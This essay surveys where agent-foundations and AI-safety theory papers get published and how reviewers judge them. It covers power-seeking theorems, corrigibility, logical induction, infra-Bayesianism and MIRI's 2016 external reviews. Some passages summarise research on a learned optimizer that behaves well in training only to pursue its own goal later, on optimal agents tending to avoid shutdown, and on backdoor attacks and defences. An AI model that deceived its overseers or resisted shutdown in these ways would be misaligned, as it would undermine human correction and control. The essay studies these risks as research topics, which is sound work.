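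Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal what the person wants, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. For example, one can declare the person perfectly rational and define the reward as doing whatever the person does. This takes hardly any more information than describing the behaviour itself, whereas a true account of the person's wants and biases probably takes more. A machine that picked the wrong explanation could do great harm by the person's real standards. It therefore needs some assumption about how wants and actions are related, which it can't get from observation alone.

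This is a philosophical point, and philosophers had made similar ones before. It probably suited NeurIPS because inverse reinforcement learning was already an active area there, and because the result concerned a hope that researchers in that area might have held. Armstrong and Mindermann also stated it in terms those researchers used, and their proof needed no benchmark.

AI-safety researchers had long argued informally that an agent with almost any goal would want to stay switched on and keep its options open. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues, turned this argument into a claim about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and each action leads to a next state with some fixed probability and brings some reward.

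In a small example of the argument, an agent can go left, which leads to one final state, or right, from which it can reach any of three others. Each final state has a different reward, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Any four different rewards can be distributed among the states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right, so going right is best in three quarters of cases. If the left state is being switched off, most of these reward functions favour staying on. The paper proves general versions of this result using symmetries of the environment, along with a formal definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

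These theorems describe optimal behaviour across a large set of possible rewards. Developers don't pick rewards at random, and training doesn't reliably produce optimal agents, so a reader can accept every proof and still doubt that real systems will seek power. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality in another NeurIPS paper the following year. Still, the Markov decision process had given reviewers a mathematical claim they could check instead of a vague argument.

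*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) comes closest to MIRI's subject. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box. Bell and colleagues studied how a standard learning algorithm behaves when the environment can respond to the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

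Suppose the learner takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, and the predictor, who knows *p* but not the learner's next choice, fills the box with the same probability. The average payoffs are

one box: *p* × $1,000,000

both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever *p* is, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. An algorithm that learns the average payoff of each action, and increasingly favours the better one, will therefore drift towards taking both boxes. As it does so, *p* falls to zero, and the learner ends up earning $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 it would have earned by always taking one box.

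Bell and colleagues proved a general result behind such cases, that any policy the algorithm settles on must be "ratifiable", which means that each action it uses is the best one for an agent with that policy. They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some environments the algorithm will normally never settle on one. Philosophers had discussed ratifiability for decades. The new contribution was to connect it to a question machine-learning researchers already cared about, which policies a familiar class of algorithms settles on.

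*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (ICLR 2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, proves that any agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. ICLR gave the paper an honourable mention in its awards. At ICML 2025, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related result about agents that can pursue many different goals over many steps.

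The proof of the later result includes a way to extract the model from the agent's choices. To estimate how often an action leads to an outcome, one lets the agent choose between two goals for a long series of attempts, getting the outcome at most *r* times or getting it more than *r* times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying *r* and noting where the agent switches goals, one can work out the probability it must be relying on. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain such a model.

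Richens and his colleagues took a question that could have been the title of a forum post, whether a good agent needs a model of the world, and turned it into a theorem. One of the theorem's assumptions is a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. Theorists often use such bounds. The question also mattered to people building agents, who were arguing about whether to include an explicit world model.

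Each of these papers restated a conceptual question in terms of objects that reinforcement-learning researchers already used, and included a theorem those researchers would find relevant. None had to outperform other methods on a benchmark to be accepted. These acceptances show that the conferences will take theoretical work on idealised agents, but not how many similar papers they rejected.

### A concept without a theorem

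*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is a harder case because it has close to 40 pages of definitions, distinctions and arguments but no theorem or experiment. It examines what happens if training produces a "mesa-optimizer", its term for a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal might differ from the one used in training, and the system might behave well during training only so that it can pursue its own goal later. The paper appeared as a preprint and a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, and its vocabulary spread widely among people working on AI safety.

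"Risks from Learned Optimization" had among its co-authors Joar Skalse, who also worked on "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments", and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. They could clearly prove theorems, but this paper was valuable because it gave people a way to talk about a possible failure. Its length alone would have been a problem at NeurIPS, which in 2025 allowed nine pages of content and left reviewers free to ignore the rest.

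Part of the idea reached a leading conference three years later, once researchers had built an example of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game competently, but it had learned the wrong goal. The experiment gave reviewers a failure they could see, though it didn't show the scheming that most worried Hubinger and his co-authors, or even that the agent was searching for ways to reach a goal.

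Concept & Feasibility, one of the new NeurIPS types, is for a highly novel idea too large to validate in a single paper. Authors can support their claims with some combination of empirical, analytical and conceptual arguments, but the guidance also covers how they should choose their evaluations, and both of its examples have experiments. One introduced capsule networks, a new neural-network design, and tested them on images of handwritten digits. The other proposed a faster way to fit statistical models and tried it on large datasets. A reviewer would have to read the guidance very liberally to accept a conceptual paper like *Risks from Learned Optimization* under this heading.

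Negative Results looks more promising for work such as the analysis of utility indifference. One of NeurIPS's examples is a 2017 proof that no risk score can satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. A negative result doesn't have to include a remedy, and a proof alone can establish it. *Corrigibility* has the right form, because it proves that a plausible proposal fails in particular ways.

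It would probably have struggled with the other requirements. A negative result has to contradict a popular belief, and NeurIPS adds that a result about something few people would want is not significant. The fairness proof met both conditions, because courts were already using risk scores and people were arguing over how to make them fair. In 2015 few people in machine learning had heard of utility indifference, so few could have been surprised to learn that it doesn't work. Early conceptual research repeatedly faces this difficulty because it often has to raise a question and show that the first answer fails before other people have thought of either.

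### Position papers

ICML and NeurIPS also have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do. ICML requires a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and the paper must discuss opposing views and propose steps someone could take. ICML reviewers rate each paper on support, significance, discussion potential, clarity and related work, and are not supposed to comment on whether they agree with it.

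The first NeurIPS position paper track, held in 2025, was very selective. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) counted 657 submissions, of which the organisers refused 140 without review. Many of those were "semi-technical" papers whose authors urged the community to adopt their own method. Of the 496 papers left after withdrawals, 40 were accepted (NeurIPS, 2025). The organisers had planned to give a small number of papers a lot of attention, and they admitted that they had turned down some excellent ones that needed specialised expertise or were too technical for a broad discussion.

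The main tracks were far more open, as figures from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* show.

| Track | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,809 | 5,343 | 27.0% |
| NeurIPS 2025, position papers | 657 | 40 | 6.1% |

NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical topics in the track's first year, and that the reviewers' expertise might have been part of the cause. For the second year, the organisers planned to share a pool of reviewers with the other tracks and bring acceptance rates closer to theirs. They also gave more weight to the quality of the argument, where the first year's track had stressed how much discussion a paper might start. According to the NeurIPS call for papers, authors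 could now support a position by reasoning alone, with methods from any discipline. Submissions rose to 969, and the organisers rejected 178 of them for breaking a rule that people must write the papers substantially themselves (NeurIPS, 2026).

Some recent position papers are close in spirit to agent foundations. In *Position: Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, which ICML accepted, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) tried to define what makes a task or some data worth exploring. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given object. NeurIPS recommends a 2025 paper on whether causal inference needs its own formal framework as an example of a good position paper. It takes a stance on the foundations of its subject, and its main contribution is not a new algorithm.

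The NeurIPS position-paper format suits arguments about priorities better than attempts to understand something. A position paper must argue for what people should do, and the organisers may reject it if it clearly belongs in another track. *Embedded Agency* could yield a decent position paper titled "Machine Learning Should Stop Treating Agents as Separate from Their Environments". But much of its nine pages would have to defend that recommendation, whereas most of the original explains why the problems are hard.

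### A journal with a lower bar for significance

Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal launched in 2022, mainly judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. TMLR deliberately doesn't ask them whether the paper is important to the whole field, so a correct theorem about Newcomblike learning could qualify even if it interested only fifty readers. Authors can submit at any time of year.

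Papers published in TMLR can now also be presented at conferences. Of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS invited to its 2026 meeting, 64 came from TMLR. This makes TMLR probably the best machine-learning venue for an agent-foundations paper that has solid results but a small audience. The paper still needs a connection to machine learning and claims that reviewers can check. An essay that mainly offers a better way to think about a problem may contain no such claims.

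TMLR is also struggling with the number of papers that AI has made possible. In 2026 it introduced annual quotas for authors, began adding one AI-generated review of each submission's soundness, and put more emphasis on clear writing in its acceptance criteria. An editor chose ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss the work, and most could not answer basic or technical questions. ICLR has a rule that affects outsiders more directly. For its 2027 conference, it allows each author at most one paper on which none of the authors qualifies as a reviewer. Independent researchers who are new to the field can still submit one paper, but they will need a co-author with a record in the field for any others.

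The same flood has made it harder to publish conceptual work without any review. Since 31 October 2025, moderators of the computer-science section of arXiv, the field's main preprint server, have accepted only review articles and position papers that have passed peer review at a journal or conference. Workshop review generally doesn't count. The moderators said that they were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and that language models had made these easy to produce. They described the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy, because they had only ever accepted such papers at their discretion.

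Ordinary research papers are exempt, so Turner or Richens could still post a new theorem at once. If a moderator classified a paper like *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a position paper, it would first need acceptance by a journal or a conference's position track. It could still go on the Alignment Forum the same day, where people in the field would read it, but most machine-learning researchers would not see it there.

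## What theory venues count as a result

It is very hard to get a paper into a theory venue without a theorem, whereas machine-learning conferences also accept other kinds of support for a claim. The most relevant theory conferences for learning are COLT (the Conference on Learning Theory) and ALT (Algorithmic Learning Theory), which publish mathematical work on the subject. For theoretical computer science as a whole, they are STOC (the Symposium on Theory of Computing) and FOCS (Foundations of Computer Science). All four look promising for agent foundations, because theorists can prove results about powerful agents before any exist.

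### What the conferences ask for

COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires submissions to include every proof needed to support their results, and reviewers judge contribution, novelty and significance mainly from the first twelve pages. ALT's reviewers judge clarity, significance and originality, according to its *Submission instructions*. Its *call for papers* includes theoretical work on AI safety and alignment among its topics, and ALT gives an award for a paper that is exceptionally concise or otherwise elegant. STOC's 2027 call and FOCS's *Call For Papers* (2026) both require proofs complete enough for a reader to verify the main claims, and an explanation of why the result matters given earlier work. Both also encourage papers that raise important problems.

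None of the four formally requires a rate, meaning a statement of how fast a learner improves, or a matching bound, meaning a proof that nobody can do better. But learning theorists very often prove one or the other. In a textbook example, a forecaster hears from *N* advisers every day and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 depending on how wrong its forecast is. A simple algorithm follows a weighted average of the advisers and cuts the weight of those who do badly. After *T* days, its regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best adviser, is at most

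√(*T* ln *N* / 2)

With 100 advisers, this comes to about 152 after 10,000 days, or 0.015 a day. After a million days it is about 1,517, or 0.0015 a day. Theorists have also proved that no algorithm can guarantee much less when there are many advisers and many days.

People who ask for a "crisp theorem" usually want an exact statement about a model that reviewers already accept. They also want a hard proof and a result they can compare with earlier ones, as anyone with a new forecasting algorithm can compare it with the formula above.

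Agent-foundations papers that contain theorems usually state them exactly, as *Corrigibility* does with its six. But Soares and his colleagues had to invent their model of an agent with a shutdown button, so a reviewer would have had to accept the model before caring about the theorems. The proofs were easy, and there were no earlier theorems about shutdown buttons to improve on. I think the lack of an accepted model matters most, because it partly explains the other gaps. Researchers can't compare bounds until they agree on what to bound, and nobody knows whether a problem is hard until other people have tried it.

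COLT also publishes open problems. Authors get four pages to state a problem, explain why it matters and describe any partial results. The 2026 *Call for Open Problems* limits submissions to problems whose solution would clearly deserve acceptance at COLT. Agent foundations produces many open problems, but an author can't promise this about a problem while people still disagree about what a solution would look like.

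### Logical induction

Logical uncertainty was a problem of this sort. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution and noted that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory one. Earlier researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have. The paper is a hard case for theory venues because it has more than a hundred pages of mathematics, mostly proofs.

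Ordinary probability theory doesn't help a reasoner who is unsure of the 87,653rd digit of π. Its laws require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, so a reasoner who obeyed those laws would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Each day a slow theorem-prover releases a few more proved sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders respond. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

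A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs in any outcome that the theorems proved so far leave open. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose the reasoner looks at one distant digit of π after another and prices the claim that each is a 7 at 50 cents. A trader sells shares in 100 of these claims for a total of $50. About ten of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader pays out about $10 and keeps about $40. It has to wait for the prover to settle each batch of bets before making the next, because otherwise its possible losses would keep growing. But it can repeat this forever, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

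At 12 cents the trader could make an average of 2 cents a share by selling, and at 8 cents it could make the same amount by buying. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. If the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 1" at 60 cents, a trader can sell it one share of each for $1.30 and pay out at most $1. A reasoner who keeps making this mistake will lose an unlimited amount of money, so it must learn to price such pairs sensibly, even when the programs would take too long to run.

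Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can satisfy the criterion. Each day the algorithm takes a growing list of traders, restrains any that might exceed a budget, and merges them all into one large trader. It then searches for prices that limit the large trader's gain to half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, for a total of no more than $1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader would make unlimited money too, which the $1 limit rules out.

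They then derived many good properties from the criterion. The reasoner's probabilities converge to a logically consistent limit. It learns patterns among mathematical claims long before the prover reaches them. It comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. These results were surprising because they all follow from one condition about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had justified ordinary probability theory with a similar condition, that nobody should be able to make a sure profit from a person's bets.

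### A guarantee with no date attached

A learning theorist would want to know how good the prices are on day 10,000, which the logical induction criterion does not specify. A trader has to make unlimited profits to exploit the market, so a reasoner can make any finite number of mistakes, however bad, and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a version of this. One could replace the prices for the first billion years with random numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

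This doesn't suit an audience used to regret bounds. A COLT author can extend the forecasting result above to a wider class of problems, or reduce the regret by a constant factor, and reviewers can see the improvement at once. The logical induction criterion doesn't give them a number to reduce. "Logical Induction" acknowledges that its guarantees come with "poor convergence bounds" at best, and describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

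However, a reviewer who insisted on a general rate would be asking for something impossible. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every sentence, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within 10 cents of its final value. The final price is $1 for any provable sentence and $0 for any disprovable one, so anyone could tell every provable sentence of arithmetic from every disprovable one by running the algorithm until the stated day and checking the price. Logicians have known for decades that no program can do this, so no such formula exists. A fair reviewer might instead ask for a rate on easier claims, such as those about digits of π, which a program can always settle in a known time.

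MIRI released the full paper in September 2016, the same year that outside experts reviewed two of its forerunners, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*. A much shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge. Many of the computer scientists, logicians, economists and philosophers who attend TARK had long seen it as a defect that their models assume a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs. In 2023 TARK also published *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, in which Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended a similar approach from beliefs to choices.

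Logical induction was published at TARK, a peer-reviewed venue much smaller than COLT or STOC. The mathematics was rigorous enough for all three, but TARK's audience already wanted the problem solved and did not expect the solution to include a convergence rate.

### Infra-Bayesianism as a regret bound

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing posts on "infra-Bayesianism" on the Alignment Forum in 2020 and later took the ideas to COLT. They started from the observation that the usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume one of its hypotheses is exactly true, which an embedded agent like Emmy can't count on.

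An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff. For example, under one hypothesis, slot machine A might pay $1 with a probability between 30% and 90%, and machine B with a probability between 50% and 60%, where the probabilities may change within those ranges every round for unknown reasons. In the worst case, a play on A is worth 30 cents on average and a play on B is worth 50 cents, so the agent chooses B.

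Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* appeared at COLT in 2025. In their framework, each hypothesis assigns every decision a set of this kind, and an opponent who has watched everything so far picks from the set. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is right, and its regret is how far it falls short of the best payoff it could have guaranteed if it had known. In the slot-machine example, that guaranteed payoff is 50 cents a round.

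One of Appel and Kosoy's theorems shows which of these problems a learner can learn reasonably fast, meaning that its total regret grows no faster than some power of *T* smaller than 1. If regret grew as *T* to the power 3/4, it could be 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and a million after 100 million rounds, so the average would fall from 0.1 a round to 0.01. Roughly, learning this fast is possible exactly when the amount a learner can still lose shrinks quickly enough as the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out become harder to tell apart.

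Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to settle the question. They also applied the theory to two established kinds of problem, in versions that allow for an opponent: linear bandits (slot machines whose payoffs are related in a simple way) and reinforcement learning with a limited number of states. In both cases they improved on the best known regret bounds, but they didn't consider how much computation their methods need.

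This is a crisp theorem in nearly every respect. The framework generalises one learning theorists already used, and reviewers could compare the new bounds with published ones. The translation kept the central idea, that an agent can do well in a world it cannot fully model, and the opponent who reacts to the agent's actions.

Much of the rest stayed on the forum, including a treatment of Newcomb's problem in which the agent assumes that it will receive an infinite reward if the predictor ever guesses wrong. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it never counts on this happening, so it expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, and takes one. Other posts discussed how an agent should update a set of distributions and how it could locate itself in a physical universe. The COLT paper's two applications are ordinary learning problems, and someone who works on bandits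 can use its results without being interested in embedded agents. That must have made the paper easier to review, but it also means COLT's approval covers the regret bounds, not the larger claim that infra-Bayesianism is a good account of how an embedded agent should reason.

### Theorists against their own norm

Theorists have argued among themselves about whether they overvalue hard proofs. On 7 March 2008 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson posted on his blog a protest by ten prominent members of the field, including Richard Karp, Shafi Goldwasser and Christos Papadimitriou. Aaronson, Borodin, Chazelle and colleagues (2008) complained in *Statement on Conceptual Contributions in Theory* that program committees gave the most weight to technical considerations and treated simplicity as a drawback. They used "conceptual contribution" to mean something that can be explained briefly, with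 little notation, and that changes how people see a subject.

The signatories also warned that once people understand a new concept, it seems obvious to them and they forget that it wasn't obvious before. They suggested that anyone who dismisses a paper as obvious should have to answer the question "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

The 2008 STOC committee had already agreed to be more open to such papers. Lee (2008), in *STOC Business Meeting, Part I*, reports that the committee added a sentence to its call encouraging papers that broaden the reach of theory or raise important problems. The current STOC and FOCS calls include almost the same sentence.

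The theorist James Lee also gave the best defence of technical depth. Theorists mostly study idealised versions of real problems. New versions are easy to invent, so someone has to decide which are worth having. Lee often judges a new model by whether it needs new mathematics. In the discussion he made up a paper about a satellite that must photograph a series of places and wait a while at each. This problem reduces to the familiar one of finding a short tour, so the model teaches nothing new, even though it sounds novel and useful. To reduce it, one adds half of each place's expected waiting time to every route that touches that place. A tour uses two routes at each place, so this counts each waiting time exactly once.

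Commenters on Aaronson's post of the statement raised other objections. One, called Kirk, wrote that a theory committee can't judge whether economists or physicists will find a result surprising, and can only check whether the technical part is deep. One of his examples was a paper by Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan on whether two intelligent beings could communicate without any shared language. He would not have strongly supported it for STOC, which published it that year. The mathematician Gil Kalai thought it was right to set a high bar for papers that claim a conceptual breakthrough, and pointed out that the best of them had usually been good technically as well. An anonymous commenter on Lee's report worried that committees would judge conceptual papers by their authors' names, which is also a danger in agent foundations.

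The protest seems to have had little immediate effect. Oded Goldreich, who had signed the 2008 statement, used a rough grading scale in *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?* (2009) to describe which papers got in. He thought papers that scored 6 or 7 for technical difficulty and 3 or 4 for their conceptual message were often accepted, while papers that scored 7 for the message and 4 for difficulty rarely were. He blamed competition, arguing that reviewers who have to rank people fall back on difficulty because it is easier to assess and argue about than importance. He had no hard figures and relied on the reviews he had seen.

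Even Goldreich would not have published all deconfusion work, because he thought a conceptual message without supporting technical details isn't science. He was asking for more papers like *Corrigibility*, which has a useful idea and easy proofs, but probably not for papers like *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

### Did ITCS keep its purpose?

Goldreich was also involved in a new conference meant to correct the imbalance. Andrew Yao started it at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2010 as Innovations in Computer Science, and it became Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) in 2012. Its stated purpose was to promote research with a strong conceptual message. In *The Two-Conference Solution*, Aaronson jokingly described it as a partition between warring "Technicians" and "Conceptualists".

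Early opinions of ITCS were mixed. Goldreich liked the first programme but thought the competitive attitudes had survived. Mitzenmacher (2011) could not distinguish one year's papers from those at STOC or FOCS by their titles. Bernard Chazelle, who chaired the steering committee and so was hardly neutral, disagreed in *Guest post on ITCS by Chazelle* (2012). He reported that organisers had told reviewers to score innovation separately. One reviewer had warned that a submission was good enough for STOC but perhaps not innovative enough for ITCS.

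Michael Mitzenmacher's later verdict on ITCS is more persuasive, because he had opposed the conference from the start. In *ITCS 2020, Reflections*, Mitzenmacher (2020) found that after ten years it was noticeably more willing than other major theory conferences to accept a paper for its underlying idea. He still called it a "band-aid". Only a little over 100 people had registered, and many theory papers were going to NeurIPS, ICML and similar conferences because theorists had no room for them or didn't think them significant enough.

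The call's wording has since moved away from the original aim. In its 2023 call, ITCS still sought research with "a strong conceptual message". By 2025, it sought innovative or bold agendas that could be "conceptual, technical, or methodological", and the 2027 wording is similar, so a conceptual message is still welcome but no longer required. The 2027 call also invites new concepts and models, and bold visions "even if preliminary", but it requires clear proofs of all central claims, as the 2023 call did.

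On paper, that is the closest match to agent foundations among the large theory conferences. ITCS has published at least one paper by alignment researchers, *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), by Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues. They defined a game in which an attacker alters a program so that it misbehaves on one secret input, and a defender tries to notice when that input arrives. The definition was new, but they proved that a defender's chances are closely related to how easy the program is to learn, a problem theorists have studied since the 1980s. That connection would have satisfied Lee's test for a new model. *Embedded Agency* has no comparable theorem, and promising a bold vision wouldn't make up for that.

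### When machines prove the theorems

STOC changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-member committee feared that there would be too many submissions to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, even with some limits in place, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

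STOC now limits each author to five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names and are public from the start. Authors and reviewers may use AI, subject to rules on disclosure and consent. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the context and the main ideas of the proof. Production quality doesn't matter, but the *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The committee also gives substantial weight to clear writing.

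In 2026, COLT took a more relaxed approach and let authors use language models for mathematics. It encouraged them to mention when a model had supplied an interesting idea or an imaginative proof. Authors remained responsible for correctness, which they could demonstrate by rewriting the analysis properly.

People and machines are already dividing the work. For the Unique Games Conjecture, people posed the question and explained the proof, but a machine produced the difficult proof itself. Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 that a certain simple kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. Over the next two decades, theorists found that if Khot was right, this would settle how well computers can approximate a great many other problems. OpenAI released a proof in 2026. Aaronson, in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, describes how Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist at the University of Texas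 at Austin, studied it closely with Khot, other experts and an OpenAI model, and then explained it to her colleagues in a series of talks.

A hard proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because nobody could produce one otherwise. That is no longer true, so STOC now wants to see the author talk. Difficulty can still help with Lee's problem of judging new models. A reviewer could give a machine the older theorems and see whether it can derive the new one in a few minutes, as it could for the satellite. But this only tests whether a model differs from earlier ones, not whether it has a point.

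This could help agent-foundations researchers, because someone with a promising definition and no talent for long proofs can now get theorems about it, and reviewers have less reason to hold an easy proof against a good idea. But everybody else can do the same, so correct theorems about badly chosen definitions are becoming very easy to produce. Committees will therefore have to decide which definitions are worth having. Kirk thought in 2008 that committees weren't qualified to do that, and theorists have had little practice at it since.

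## How computer scientists reviewed agent-foundations papers in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder interested in AI risk, was considering a large grant to MIRI but found it hard to judge the quality of the institute's research, so it asked academics to review some of the papers. Most were unimpressed, although a specialist in machine-checked proof admired one paper. Many of the reports are public, along with MIRI's replies and the forecasts Nate Soares made before the reviews began. This is the best-documented test of how outside computer scientists judge agent-foundations work.

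### The papers and the reviewers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers, one about software that replaces itself and two about predicting the results of long computations. The others were a draft by Vanessa Kosoy and an early form of logical induction, which MIRI presented in person because nobody had written it up. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know how much an extra researcher would contribute. It also hoped to avoid papers co-written by Paul Christiano, one of its own technical advisers.

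The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two of them reviewed each paper, except the one on self-replacing software, which had only one reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find suitable people. That makes seven reports from eight people, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. Its four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them also reviewed each paper. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the process ended with a day-long meeting.

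Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewers how new, sound and clear each paper was, and how long it would take somebody else to get the same results. It also asked how much the results improved our understanding of good reasoning by someone who can't work out every consequence of what they know. A conference referee would have had to infer from the paper that this was its aim. The advisers also had to judge whether the work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains all five external reports on the finished papers, but only four of the advisers' reports because one adviser did not give permission.

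### A specialist's praise

In "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) studied how a machine can trust its successor. The paper concerns higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof. They wanted to verify that a program always obeys some safety rule, even if it can replace all of its own code, including the part that does the replacing. For example, an operating system might rewrite its own code freely but never overwrite a certain file. The obstacle is again Gödel's theorem, which stops a program from proving its own logic reliable.

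Fallenstein and Kumar's solution relies on assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. If a statement follows, inside a formal copy of HOL, from the existence of *n* such sizes, their software proves that the statement is true in HOL itself, assuming that *n* + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes ten could therefore approve a successor that assumes nine, which could approve one that assumes eight. The builder can choose any starting number, as long as it is finite.

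The external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and the writing exceptionally good. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built such a tower in a general-purpose logic before. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start a project like this immediately, because few people both know the foundations of mathematics and are skilled at building software. One of them could probably finish in well under a year.

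The same reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a real self-updating program, and apparently had not built the proof checker that such a program would need. Soares agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

This paper fitted an existing field. Its authors had presented it in 2015 at Interactive Theorem Proving, a conference for people who build and use proof-checking software, and Kumar was a major contributor to HOL. The reviewer could compare their program with earlier ones and see that it did something new without needing an opinion about AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that writing the program exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory.

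The two advisers who reviewed the paper respected the work but doubted that it mattered for safety. One thought it was a meaningful step and about as promising as other safety research. The other found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still rated it less promising than usual, because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems. Soares answered that if the rules of thumb approximate a method that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. Checking the paper could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about the future of AI.

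### Two papers about unfinished computations

The other two papers whose reviews Open Philanthropy published were early attempts at logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) began with an existing ideal, a "coherent" set of probabilities. Such a set gives every theorem a probability of 1, and if two claims can't both be true, it gives "one or the other" the sum of their probabilities. No program can compute such a set, so earlier researchers had looked for programs whose probabilities approach a coherent set over time. But a program could meet that standard by giving silly probabilities to a claim about a computation until it had run the computation, and then switching to 0 or 1.

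Garrabrant and colleagues wanted sensible probabilities before that point. Their main condition applies when a fast program can list an endless series of sets of three claims, with exactly one claim in each set provably true. The sum of the three probabilities must approach 1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs are far too long to find.

Other good behaviour follows quickly. Suppose *A* and *B* are provably equivalent, and write P for the probabilities. Exactly one of *A* and "not *A*" is true, and so is exactly one of *B* and "not *A*". With an obvious falsehood as the third claim in each set, the condition gives, in the long run,

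P(*A*) + P(not *A*) → 1

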